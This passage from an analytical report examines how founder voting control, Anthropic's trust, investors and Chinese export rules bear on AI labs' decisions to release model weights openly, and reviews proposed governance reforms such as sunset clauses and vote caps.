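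Class E probably exists partly for this purpose, since it gives employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, public investors cannot abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, and the founders cannot abolish it alone, so the employees decide whether it survives a serious conflict.

Employees are a real check if they believe the trustees are right about the danger. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But they also work for the founders and often own stock that would rise in value after a successful launch. Anyone who left in protest for a rival developer would lose the Class E vote.

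OpenAI's staff reversed their board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may not need to do that, because they can legally help remove the trust's power. A vote could make a conflict more orderly than threats of resignation would. It also gives the founders a legal way to win, which Altman did not have.

Speed could matter as much as votes. If the trust has all its seats filled and its directors are willing, the board can halt a launch before shareholders vote on changing the trust. If the model is on Anthropic's own servers, the founders could then win the vote and launch it later, so the trustees would only have delayed the release.

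### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic ran the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that gave defenders time to find weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, defenders have found more than 33,000 serious security flaws with Claude.

The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, but as far as is known, the company did not need their approval. The decision belonged to Anthropic's management under the board's supervision, and it is unclear whether the directors voted on it.

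This is a good example of restraint at a company with an unusual structure, but it doesn't show that the structure caused the restraint. Management and the trustees apparently wanted the same thing. A limited release also had business advantages, because it impressed large customers with the model's abilities and reduced the risk of a damaging cyberattack linked to Anthropic. The trust's influence would be much clearer in a case where management wanted a wide release and gave way.

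### The dropped commitment to pause

Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. That month Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitments to pause with nonbinding plans.

The old policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors made the decision and the trustees advised. The trustees made no known public objection. They may have agreed, or they may have disagreed in private and been overruled.

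The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board, since Anthropic announced their majority only in April. So the episode is a poor test of the present arrangement. A stronger trust might have blocked the change, but the trust's directors have not restored the commitment since.

The case for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Mowshowitz finds the same view in the prospectus. He writes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants the whole industry to adopt other measures for slowing down. He also writes that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

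The argument is reasonable if rivals would catch up quickly. It also means that Anthropic will keep going in the situation where keeping the old promise would have hurt it most. The change also weakened the trust, because trustees can no longer point to a published rule and ask why the company has not stopped. They would have to argue from their own judgment that a pause was necessary, against executives who know far more about the models.

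### Protection from investors

Anthropic defends the structure mainly by arguing that it keeps short-term investors from pushing the company off its mission. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story, quotes the filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns.

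An activist fund that bought every Class A share the founders do not own would still lose any vote on which the founders agreed. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing investors to approve the founders' new shares, so shareholders had some say in giving up the power to outvote the founders.

Investors and suppliers can still apply pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back an important model and missed a target, it could lose access to some of that money without Google casting a vote. SoftBank used similar leverage when it made its investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring.

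Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was then. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and was generating cash, so it could probably afford to delay one model for a few months. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if its sales keep growing quickly, regardless of how voting power is divided.

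### Doubts about the trust

Popular AI also warns that the structure gives a small group control over decisions about safety and access. Seven founders are a broader group than one, but the rule for disagreements helps only if some of them are willing to disagree. They have worked together for years and may share the same blind spots.

The history of similar bodies is discouraging, though short. A Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, discussed in Fortune (2026), counts only three companies that let guardians of a mission override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism, and OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman.

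Those failures had different causes. Ben & Jerry's had a corporate parent with its own commercial interests, while OpenAI's directors lost the support of their staff. Anthropic has no parent company, but its trust could fail the way OpenAI's board did, because employees may hold the deciding votes.

Secrecy was a fair complaint for most of the trust's existence. As late as October 2026, loops was urging Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Now that the trust agreement is on file, outsiders can judge the rules better, but they still cannot see how often the trustees have objected to a release or what happened when they did.

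The trust is meant to keep commercial competition from overriding the mission, but it has not visibly changed Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI. The trustees have had the right to elect most of the directors since April 2026, and Dario Amodei remains chief executive and has kept the same strategy. Either the trustees think he is right to continue, or they doubt they could stop him if they tried.

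## Whether ownership structure explains which models are released openly

Meta and OpenAI have each published the weights of some models and kept others closed, while Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. The three companies are controlled in very different ways, but they also differ in what they sell and how strong their models are, so comparing only these three is weak evidence about the effect of a founder's votes. If founder control makes companies more open, then SpaceX, Google and DeepSeek, where founders hold most of the votes, should also be more open.

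### Musk's open models and late promises

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, six days after he announced that it would. The model had 314 billion parameters and a licence that allowed commercial use, but xAI had not yet trained this version to hold a conversation. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, accusing it of abandoning its commitment to openness, so publishing Grok helped him in that dispute.

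Seventeen months later, in August 2025, xAI released its next open model, Grok 2.5. Musk described it as "our best model last year", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. By then xAI was selling Grok 4. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that the new licence was also stricter, limiting commercial products derived from the model.

At the same time, Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. Asked about it in February 2026, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly (2026). That spring he testified in his case against OpenAI, whose lawyer asked whether xAI had opened its advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The lawyer also produced an old email exchange in which Musk answered "yup" to a suggestion that OpenAI become less open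 as AI advanced.

Musk promised on social media to open-source Grok 3, and nobody at the company had the votes to hold him to it. By July 2026 users were complaining that they could still use the model only through the company's own services (*Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*). No release appears to have followed.

xAI's legal form changed between its two open releases. It began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to a public benefit corporation. The Decoder explains that state law required a yearly outside assessment of its effect on society and a public report. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It published one model before the change and one after, so the legal form does not explain which models it opened. The yearly report might, however, have given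 outsiders an occasion to ask why Grok 3 was late.

Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies, so the purchase gave nobody else a decisive vote on releases. The AI division, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.6 in August through two coding tools, Cursor and its own Grok Build, and kept the weights private.

The company can still release code quickly when it wants to. In July, users found that Grok Build could upload whole folders from their computers, including password files. The company disabled the feature and published the tool's source code a day after the backlash began (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). The code let people check what the program did with their files, but the release did not include the weights of any Grok model.

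### Google's open Gemma and closed Gemini

Google publishes its Gemma models but sells access to its larger Gemini models, which it keeps on its own servers. It released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024 and built them with technology from Gemini. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that generally keep their most advanced models closed.

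Google's policy of releasing Gemma openly and keeping Gemini closed makes commercial sense. Developers get a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and those who need something stronger can pay for Gemini. A company without a controlling founder could easily choose the same policy.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of Alphabet's votes, but neither is known to have decided which family of models Google would publish. Sonnenfeld and Tian credit the founders' control with helping Google build strong models, because Page and Brin could ignore analysts who for years pressed Alphabet to cut its spending on long-term projects, including AI research and DeepMind.

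Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, had no such votes. He sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he came to complain that he was just another employee, without the deciding vote on what DeepMind produced. He resigned in August 2026. Nothing indicates that he wanted to publish Gemini's weights, so his departure is poor evidence about openness, but it does illustrate how little authority a founder keeps over releases after selling the company.

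### DeepSeek's founder and his investors

DeepSeek has released all its models since R1, in January 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell them. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, financed the company through his hedge fund and took no outside money until 2026.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the company's first funding round, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts his holding after the round at 84.29% of the shares and 100% of the votes. Most outside investors reportedly received no votes or board seats and agreed not to sell for five years. The same article describes a state AI fund as an investor with voting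 rights, which is inconsistent with Liang having every vote. DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms.

A second round raised between 100 billion and 105.5 billion yuan and reduced Liang's stake to about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The 31 outside investors, including the internet company Tencent, bought into a limited partnership that owns shares in DeepSeek. They receive economic benefits through the partnership, but its general partner, which is 99% owned by Liang, controls it.

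Unlike dual-class shares, Liang's partnership lets him control the votes on shares that other people paid for. He hardly needs that power yet, because a two-thirds stake would give him a majority even with one vote per share.

If open releases reduced DeepSeek's value by $10 billion, Liang Wenfeng would bear about $6.7 billion of the loss, whereas Mark Zuckerberg would bear about $1.3 billion of an equal loss at Meta. Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory of small-minority controllers suggests that Zuckerberg would indulge a costly belief in openness more readily than Liang, but Liang has published his best models more consistently.

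Liang may not think openness is costly. He told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that this was compatible with making money, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ChinaTalk, which read leaked minutes of the meeting, reports that most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from businesses. Companies that run the models on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing, so the money must come from those that use its servers. Liang apparently suggested that this business could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026.

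According to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek protects this income by keeping some of its engineering methods private and by charging so little that other companies struggle to profit from hosting the same models. The article also gives reasons for doubt. Free copies draw away paying users, and a customer who runs a model independently can easily switch to another.

Investors who could vote might have pressed those objections harder. Jiang reports that Liang told the investors DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Fortune (2026) adds that he pledged in at least one meeting to keep developing open models. After the minutes leaked, he reportedly paused a new funding round and delayed plans for a stock market listing. A chief executive who needed the investors' money immediately, or whom they could dismiss, would have found it difficult to do the same.

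The investors still came back, and DeepSeek's second round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. These institutions may have more influence than their legal rights give them, since the Chinese government can put pressure on a company without owning any of it.

### Moonshot's filtered model and Alibaba's closed one

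Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the increase, and Moonshot still released a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one.

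The company launched the model on October 23, 2026, and the weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but kept its strongest ones for paying customers. Bloomberg reports in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights. Earlier models in the Max series were closed too. Alibaba runs a large cloud-computing business, and a closed flagship model gives customers a reason to use its cloud services.

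No founder holds a majority of Alibaba's votes. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of mostly senior managers, has the exclusive right to nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on these nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. The managers can therefore keep control of the board without dual-class shares. As with Gemini, no public record shows whether anyone on the board considered publishing Qwen4-Max.

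### China's draft export controls

A Chinese founder with every vote may still need the government's permission to publish. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft treats different kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Treatment under the draft |
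| --- | --- |
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
| Using a model through a website, app or paid interface | Not covered |
| Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| New open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

People abroad can download open weights as soon as a company posts them, so the first publication of a restricted model would probably count as an export. The state would have to act before publication, because the exemption for public technology would apply afterwards. If officials refused to license a release, no shareholder could override them.

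The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Simplified licensing suggests the ministry does not want to end open releases. But a company could sell overseas access to a restricted model without a licence, while it might need one to release the model's weights openly, so the draft makes the closed option slightly easier.

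According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The proposal did not prevent Moonshot from releasing its weights 19 days after the government published the draft. It is unclear whether the model fell under the rules or whether Moonshot registered it.

### Eleven release decisions

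The table includes at least one decision from each company. Where it lists several people who could have stopped a release, some had the legal power to do so but were unlikely to use it against a controlling founder.

| Model | Date | Form of release | Who held voting control | Who decided, on the record | Who could have stopped it | Was a stop used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | February 2024 | Open weights | Page and Brin together | Google; no person identified | Google's managers, Alphabet's board | None known |
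| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Open weights | Musk | Musk | Musk | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open weights | Liang | DeepSeek; no person identified | Liang, the Chinese government | None known |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open weights | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Altman | Altman, the board, its safety committee | Altman postponed it twice |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Open weights, restrictive licence | Musk | Musk | Musk | No |
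| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Limited access | No single holder | Anthropic's management | Management, the board | Management held back a wide release |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed service | Zuckerberg | Wang explained the decision | Wang, Zuckerberg, the board | Wang ruled out open weights |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Closed service | Musk | SpaceXAI; no person identified | Musk, the board | None known |
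| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights | Zuckerberg | Meta's AI laboratory | Wang, Zuckerberg, the board | None known |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Open weights | Unclear | Moonshot; no person identified | Moonshot's managers, the Chinese government | None known |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed service | No majority holder; a partnership nominates most directors | Alibaba; no person identified | Alibaba's managers, its board | None known |

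Management made every known decision in the table to stop or delay a release. No shareholder vote, outside director, trustee or regulator is known to have blocked any of these releases. OpenAI's later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra also appears to have been a management decision. Boards may have intervened in private, but no such intervention is on the public record.

### Founder control

Founders controlled the company in seven of the ten decisions that remain after excluding Kimi, whose voting control is unclear. Five of those seven decisions produced open weights, compared with one of the three at companies without a controlling founder. On these numbers, founder control seems to favor openness.

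Ten decisions are too few to show that founder control explains which models are released openly. If the six open releases were spread at random over the ten decisions, then a third of the time at least five would fall among the seven decisions made at founder-controlled companies. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a link, because it treats Musk's three decisions as independent.

The pattern also depends on which models one counts. Of the four founder-controlled companies, only DeepSeek, which is Chinese, publishes its best models. SpaceX kept Grok 4.6 closed, Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, and Google keeps Gemini closed. None of the three companies without a controlling founder publishes its best model. When only the best models are counted, nearly all of the apparent effect of founder control comes from DeepSeek.

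A company's nationality may predict open release better than its ownership structure does. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before October 2026, Chinese companies had published more than 20 open models that were better than the best Western ones. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek were among the leaders. Unusual founders are unlikely to be the main cause at so many companies in one country. The companies share more obvious reasons, such as limited access to advanced chips and the need to win foreign users who might hesitate to send data to China.

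Founder control may still matter at DeepSeek. Liang has turned down some ordinary ways of making money, and investors cannot replace him with someone more commercial. His voting control lets him keep releasing models openly, but it does not explain why he chose to, since Musk has at least as much control over SpaceX and has kept his newest models closed.

### Commercial position

A company that sells access to its model can charge more when customers have no equally good free alternative. Publishing the weights gives up much of that advantage. If a similar open model already exists, the company has less to lose, and it may gain developers, publicity or influence over the tools people use. If this explanation is right, companies behind the frontier should publish more than the leaders, and the leaders should publish mainly old or small models.

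Most of the American open releases were models less advanced than the company's best. Grok 2.5 was a year old when it was released openly, Gemma was much smaller than Gemini, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was weaker than its closed o3. Muse Spark 1.2 was, according to Nolan, Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to publish it, but it no longer was by the time Meta did so.

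Lambert places Muse Spark Open close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models from the summer. Meta therefore gave away capabilities that customers could already get for free elsewhere. The licence also protected some of Meta's income, since companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta.

SpaceX's policy became less open as its models improved. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives the new model 61 points on an index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Meta was trying that same week to undercut the leaders with cheaper models, including the open Muse Glimmer. Both founders had secure control but followed opposite release policies, each suited to his company's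 place in the market.

SpaceX may have another reason to be careful about releasing models openly. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. That would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A free model good enough to take customers from Anthropic could eventually hurt SpaceX as well. This is only a possible motive, and no known statement by Musk supports it.

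Some decisions fit the commercial explanation poorly. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 even though it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The cost of its new laboratory may have made it more protective, but an explanation that can account for either choice is hard to test. Grok 3 also stayed closed, although better open models had overtaken it by the summer of 2026 and SpaceX would have lost very few sales by publishing it. Perhaps nobody thought releasing an old model was worth the effort.

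DeepSeek could provide the clearest test of whether ownership structure explains open release. If it built the world's best model, publishing the weights would give up far more revenue than it does today. Liang has said he is likely to keep the most advanced models open, but he has never had to choose between that policy and such a large commercial lead.

### Measured danger

Developers could also be withholding the models they found most dangerous in testing. Anthropic's limits on Mythos, Wang's objection to opening Muse Spark and OpenAI's delays to gpt-oss-120b all fit this explanation.

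Other companies have openly released models that pose similar dangers. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both did well on hacking tests, and both have open weights. Companies use different tests, so these results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or Meta's. Still, a general rule that dangerous models stay closed would not predict either release.

According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AI did not come up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, even though he explained his long-term plans for AI at least as capable as people and for keeping it open. This suggests that safety influences his release policy less than it influences Anthropic's, although he may discuss the dangers elsewhere, and the purpose of an investor meeting is not to review safety.

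Risk also doesn't explain why Grok 3 stayed closed. Publishing it in mid-2026 would have added little danger, because people could already download much stronger models. Outlook Business notes that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial text, but xAI still published Grok 2.5.

Test results seem to affect how companies prepare an open release more than whether they make one. Moonshot filtered its data, OpenAI took more time and Meta added safety training. Lambert estimates that Meta's extra training lowered the model's score on an index of general ability by only about one point. A company can accept a loss that small and still release the model.

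Danger and commercial position are often impossible to separate as explanations for which models a company releases openly. Publishing an older or smaller model usually costs less money and adds less danger, so both explanations predict the same choice. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative because Moonshot published it even though it was both valuable and good at hacking. That counts against danger as the deciding factor at Moonshot. It also shows that a company may give away its best product if it expects to profit in other ways.

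### Meta's reversals and the speed of change

Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta through every change in its release policy, so his control cannot explain the direction of those changes. It could explain why there were so many, if a founder who needs nobody's approval can reverse course more easily.

The available dates do not show that founder control made reversals faster. Meta published Muse Spark Open a little over six months after it launched the closed Muse Spark. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b about six months after Altman first criticized its record on open source, and he had no controlling block of votes.

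The comparison is rough because OpenAI had to develop a new model, while Meta adapted one it already had. Zuckerberg had also said in April that future Muse models would be open, so Meta's October release was less of a reversal than it appears. Still, a chief executive with the board's support can change an open-release policy without owning most of the votes.

Musk opened Grok-1 within six days of announcing that he would, but Grok 3 was still closed almost a year after he promised to open it. Majority control removes people who could delay a founder's release or make the founder keep a promise.

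Anyone who relies on a founder's commitment to openness or caution risks the founder changing his mind. Liang can sincerely promise to keep publishing models, and investors cannot force him to stop. If he changes his mind, the models he has already published will stay available, but investors cannot make him publish new ones.

Founder control could affect a company's direction more when the founder and investors disagree. OpenAI changed its structure partly because it needed SoftBank's money, whereas Liang raised far more than 100 billion yuan in two rounds while keeping control. His votes kept the models open only if his investors would otherwise have closed them. If they agreed with his plan from the start, a board they chose would have made the same decision.

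Meta's reason for closing its flagship model is similarly unclear. Zuckerberg himself may have grown more cautious about openness, or he may have been repeating advice from Wang and other managers.

### Few cases and missing records

The table covers eight companies, and just four founders or pairs of founders control the votes in seven of its rows. Adding more Llama or Grok releases would make the sample look larger without adding new controllers. Adjusting statistically for country, revenue and model quality would require many more independent companies than exist at the frontier.

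Companies also announce the models they release much more often than the ones they withhold. If Zuckerberg's directors had talked him out of publishing a model in 2025, or Anthropic's trustees had prevented a launch, outsiders might never have heard of it. The absence of known vetoes is therefore weak evidence that nobody used one, and stronger evidence that the public cannot check whether the power to block a release works.

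Even for published models, the person who announced a release may not have made the decision. Internal messages could show that Wang wanted to release Muse Spark openly and Zuckerberg refused, or the reverse. The leaked DeepSeek minutes are unusually detailed, but they record a meeting where Liang was trying to win over investors, so he had good reason to make his views sound firmer and more profitable than they were.

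Wealth and popularity with investors can help a founder keep control. Liang could keep his because he had a hedge fund to pay for the early work, and Musk could because investors badly wanted to buy into his companies. People who disliked their plans could invest elsewhere. The same advantages might affect how readily a founder releases models openly, with or without extra votes.

These cases therefore cannot show how Meta would behave if Zuckerberg lost his majority, or whether DeepSeek would close its models under another owner. They rule out only the simplest claims, such as that controlling founders always or never release models openly. A better comparison would follow one developer before and after a transfer of control, while its products and rivals stayed much the same. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was not such a transfer, because Musk controlled both companies. Anthropic's founders gained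 their guaranteed majority on general votes only in November 2026, too recently to compare releases before and after.

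## Reforms to shares, votes and boards

Most proposals to limit founder control come from pension funds and other investors who object to unequal votes at any company. They want to end a founder's extra votes after a set time, give outside shareholders votes of their own, or have someone other than the founder chair the board. Few of these investors had AI models in mind, so a reform's effect on a model release depends on how quickly it works and whom it puts in charge.

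### A seven-year limit

The Council of Institutional Investors has campaigned since 2018 for a seven-year limit, or sunset, on unequal voting rights. In *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions*, Bertsch, Borrus and Mahoney (2018) asked the New York Stock Exchange on the Council's behalf to require this sunset for all newly listed companies with unequal votes. Shareholders could extend the extra votes by up to seven years at a time if a majority of the outstanding shares in each class agreed, with one vote per share. A founder would therefore need public shareholders' consent.

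Bertsch and colleagues counted 25 American companies that had gone public since 2004 with a time limit on extra votes, ranging from three to 20 years. Four had already converted to equal votes without trouble. But those companies chose their limits, and founders who accept an end date may care least about keeping control. The evidence that the benefits of extra votes fade over time supports some limit, but not seven years in particular.

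A founder can avoid the rule by staying private. Adams and Ferreira warn that founders who cannot keep their votes may raise less money from the public. A leading AI developer could stay private more easily than most companies, as DeepSeek has shown. A private developer publishes no prospectus, so outsiders would know less about who controls its releases.

The petition's wording is also a problem because it covers any structure in which a shareholder's percentage of the votes differs from their percentage of the equity. Read literally, it includes the founders' share at Anthropic, the share that lets Anthropic's trust elect most of the board, and the stock through which the OpenAI Foundation would appoint directors after a listing. After seven years, the rule would give control of both boards to the investors whom the trust and the foundation are supposed to restrain. An exemption for trusts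 and charities would solve this, but a founder could then try to keep control through a friendly trust.

### Applying the limit to Meta

Meta listed in May 2012. A seven-year limit would have ended Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes in May 2019, almost four years before the first LLaMA release, and left him with about 13% of the votes. (The petition covered only future listings, so it would not really have applied to Meta.)

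If shareholders had granted one full extension, the extra votes would have lasted until May 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched the closed Muse Spark and five months before it published Muse Spark Open. An extension would have been hard to win, because unvoted shares count as votes against it. If 80% of Class A shares had been voted, as at the 2026 meeting, Zuckerberg would have needed more than 62% of the Class A votes cast.

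Without an extension, shareholders with equal votes would still have had no vote on releasing the weights of LLaMA or any later model. They would have voted on directors, but outside shareholders would have needed two annual meetings to replace most of the board, because Meta's charter has long provided for staggered three-year terms once Class B loses its majority.

A revolt would have been most likely in late 2022. Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value that year, and investors complained about its spending on virtual reality. If they had forced Zuckerberg out, a new chief executive would have decided what to do with LLaMA a few months later. That person might have sold access to it, published it more freely or cancelled the research to save money. The sunset could therefore have changed who made the decision without giving shareholders a say in it.

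### Falling stakes, departures and wedge caps

Extra votes can also end when the founder's stake falls too low or the founder leaves. *Dual Class Stock Presentation* (2024), by Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that advises start-ups, lists another trigger, which is a vote by the high-vote class to end its own privileges. This does not limit a founder who owns most of that class.

A founder can get around a departure clause by keeping a minor post. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer manage Alphabet day to day, but they remain directors and employees, so whether such a clause applied to them would depend on how it defined leaving.

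A cap on the wedge would directly limit the gap between votes and ownership. The table shows an illustrative cap of 20 percentage points, along with a 10% floor on the founders' stake and a seven-year limit without extensions.

| Company | Founders' stock | Founders' votes now | Votes under the cap | Would the 10% floor end the extra votes? | End of seven years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
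| Meta | 13% | 61% | 33% | No | 2019 |
| Alphabet | 6% | 52.7% | 26% | Yes | 2011 |
| SpaceX | 46% | 82.3% | 66% | No | 2033 |
| Anthropic | About 10% | At least 55% (50.1% guaranteed, the rest from their Class A shares) | About 30% | Probably, once the founders donate stock | 2033 |

The cap would end founder majorities at every company except SpaceX, where Elon Musk owns nearly half the stock. It would also have to cover the Class B holders' separate right to elect most of SpaceX's board. At Anthropic, both the cap and the floor would penalize the founders for giving away their wealth.

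Hard caps are rare. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) examined 33 large listings with several share classes and names one company with such a cap, Rocket Companies. Rocket's controlling holder had no larger a share of the votes than of the economic ownership.

Founders can also get around a cap on non-voting shares by raising the dividend on each one. The OECD gives an example from a jurisdiction that limits preference shares, which usually have no votes, to 25% of a company's capital. The controllers own 100 ordinary shares and sell investors 33 preference shares, each paying 27 times the ordinary dividend. The controllers then stay within the limit while holding all the votes and receiving only about 10% of the dividends. A useful cap would therefore have to be based on the economic value of the shares rather than their number.

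### Votes for outside shareholders

Some decisions could require the consent of shareholders other than the founder. Levine and colleagues asked SpaceX to put major deals with Musk's other companies to a vote of unaffiliated shareholders, once independent directors had approved them. According to the OECD, Italy stopped counting extra votes on certain resolutions in 2026, including mergers that lead to delisting and moves of a company's legal seat abroad.

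A rule like this could cover an exclusive licence of SpaceX's Grok models to Tesla, since Musk has an interest in both companies. It would not cover publishing Grok's weights for free, because that is not a deal with another Musk company.

A company's charter could in principle require outside shareholders to vote before it publishes a model. Shareholders would need weeks of notice and a good account of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones that the company should not describe in public. They might also approve a risky release. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at technology companies, reports that a proposal about false information from Google's AI won 28.9% of the independent vote. That proposal and the AI proposals at Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes.

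### Chairs and directors outside the founder's control

In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) asked SpaceX for an independent chair and a board that is at least two-thirds independent. Five of SpaceX's eight directors are independent, one short of that target. Meta exceeds it, with eleven of its twelve nominees independent, but Zuckerberg can still vote all of them out.

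The more useful part of the council's request is for a lead independent director at any company that insists on combining the jobs of chair and chief executive. That director would approve meeting agendas, schedules and the information given to the board, and could demand a model's safety results and call a meeting before the weights were released. With such a director, OpenAI's board might have heard about ChatGPT before its launch.

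An independent chair cannot stop a release without the other directors' support, and a controlling founder can replace them all. A charter could protect some directors by letting only outside shareholders elect and remove them. If SpaceX reserved three seats for such directors, they could question managers and put objections on record without fearing that the founder would remove them. The other five directors could still outvote them, and might leave them off the committee that reviewed the model.

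If outside shareholders elected a majority of the directors, the board could order a halt without the founder being able to remove that majority. Anthropic's board comes closest to this arrangement, although a trust elects the majority there instead of outside shareholders. At a company that a founder already controls, the charter amendment to create these seats would need the founder's votes.

### Stock exchanges

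Exchanges can impose terms on founders who want to list their companies, but competition between exchanges makes such rules hard to keep. According to the OECD, the New York Stock Exchange barred dual-class companies from 1940 to 1986. When Hong Kong's exchange admitted companies with unequal votes in 2018, it required the extra votes to end if a leader died or resigned. Bertsch and colleagues report that it rejected a time limit partly because American exchanges had none.

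The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove this competition within the United States by making every exchange adopt the same rule. It may lack the power to do so, because a federal court struck down its earlier rule on voting rights in 1990. IR Impact's *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019) reports that the council asked the commission to seek that authority. In 2026, Nasdaq listed SpaceX without a sunset.

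### Index providers

Stock index providers have a different kind of influence, because funds that track an index must buy any stock added to it. Roughly $24 trillion is tied to the S&P 500 alone, according to Bloomberg's *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry* (2026). Index providers reviewed their rules before the giant listings of 2026, mainly to decide how soon to admit the newly listed companies.

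| Index | Earliest entry for a very large new company | Voting-rights test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months, if the company is profitable and enough of its stock trades freely | None |
| Nasdaq-100 | Normally after 15 trading days, down from at least three months | None |
| Russell 1000 | After five trading days, instead of at a quarterly review | At least 5% of votes in public hands |

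S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered relaxing its requirements for very large companies but decided against it. None of those requirements concerns voting rights, so SpaceX and Anthropic can qualify without giving outside shareholders more power.

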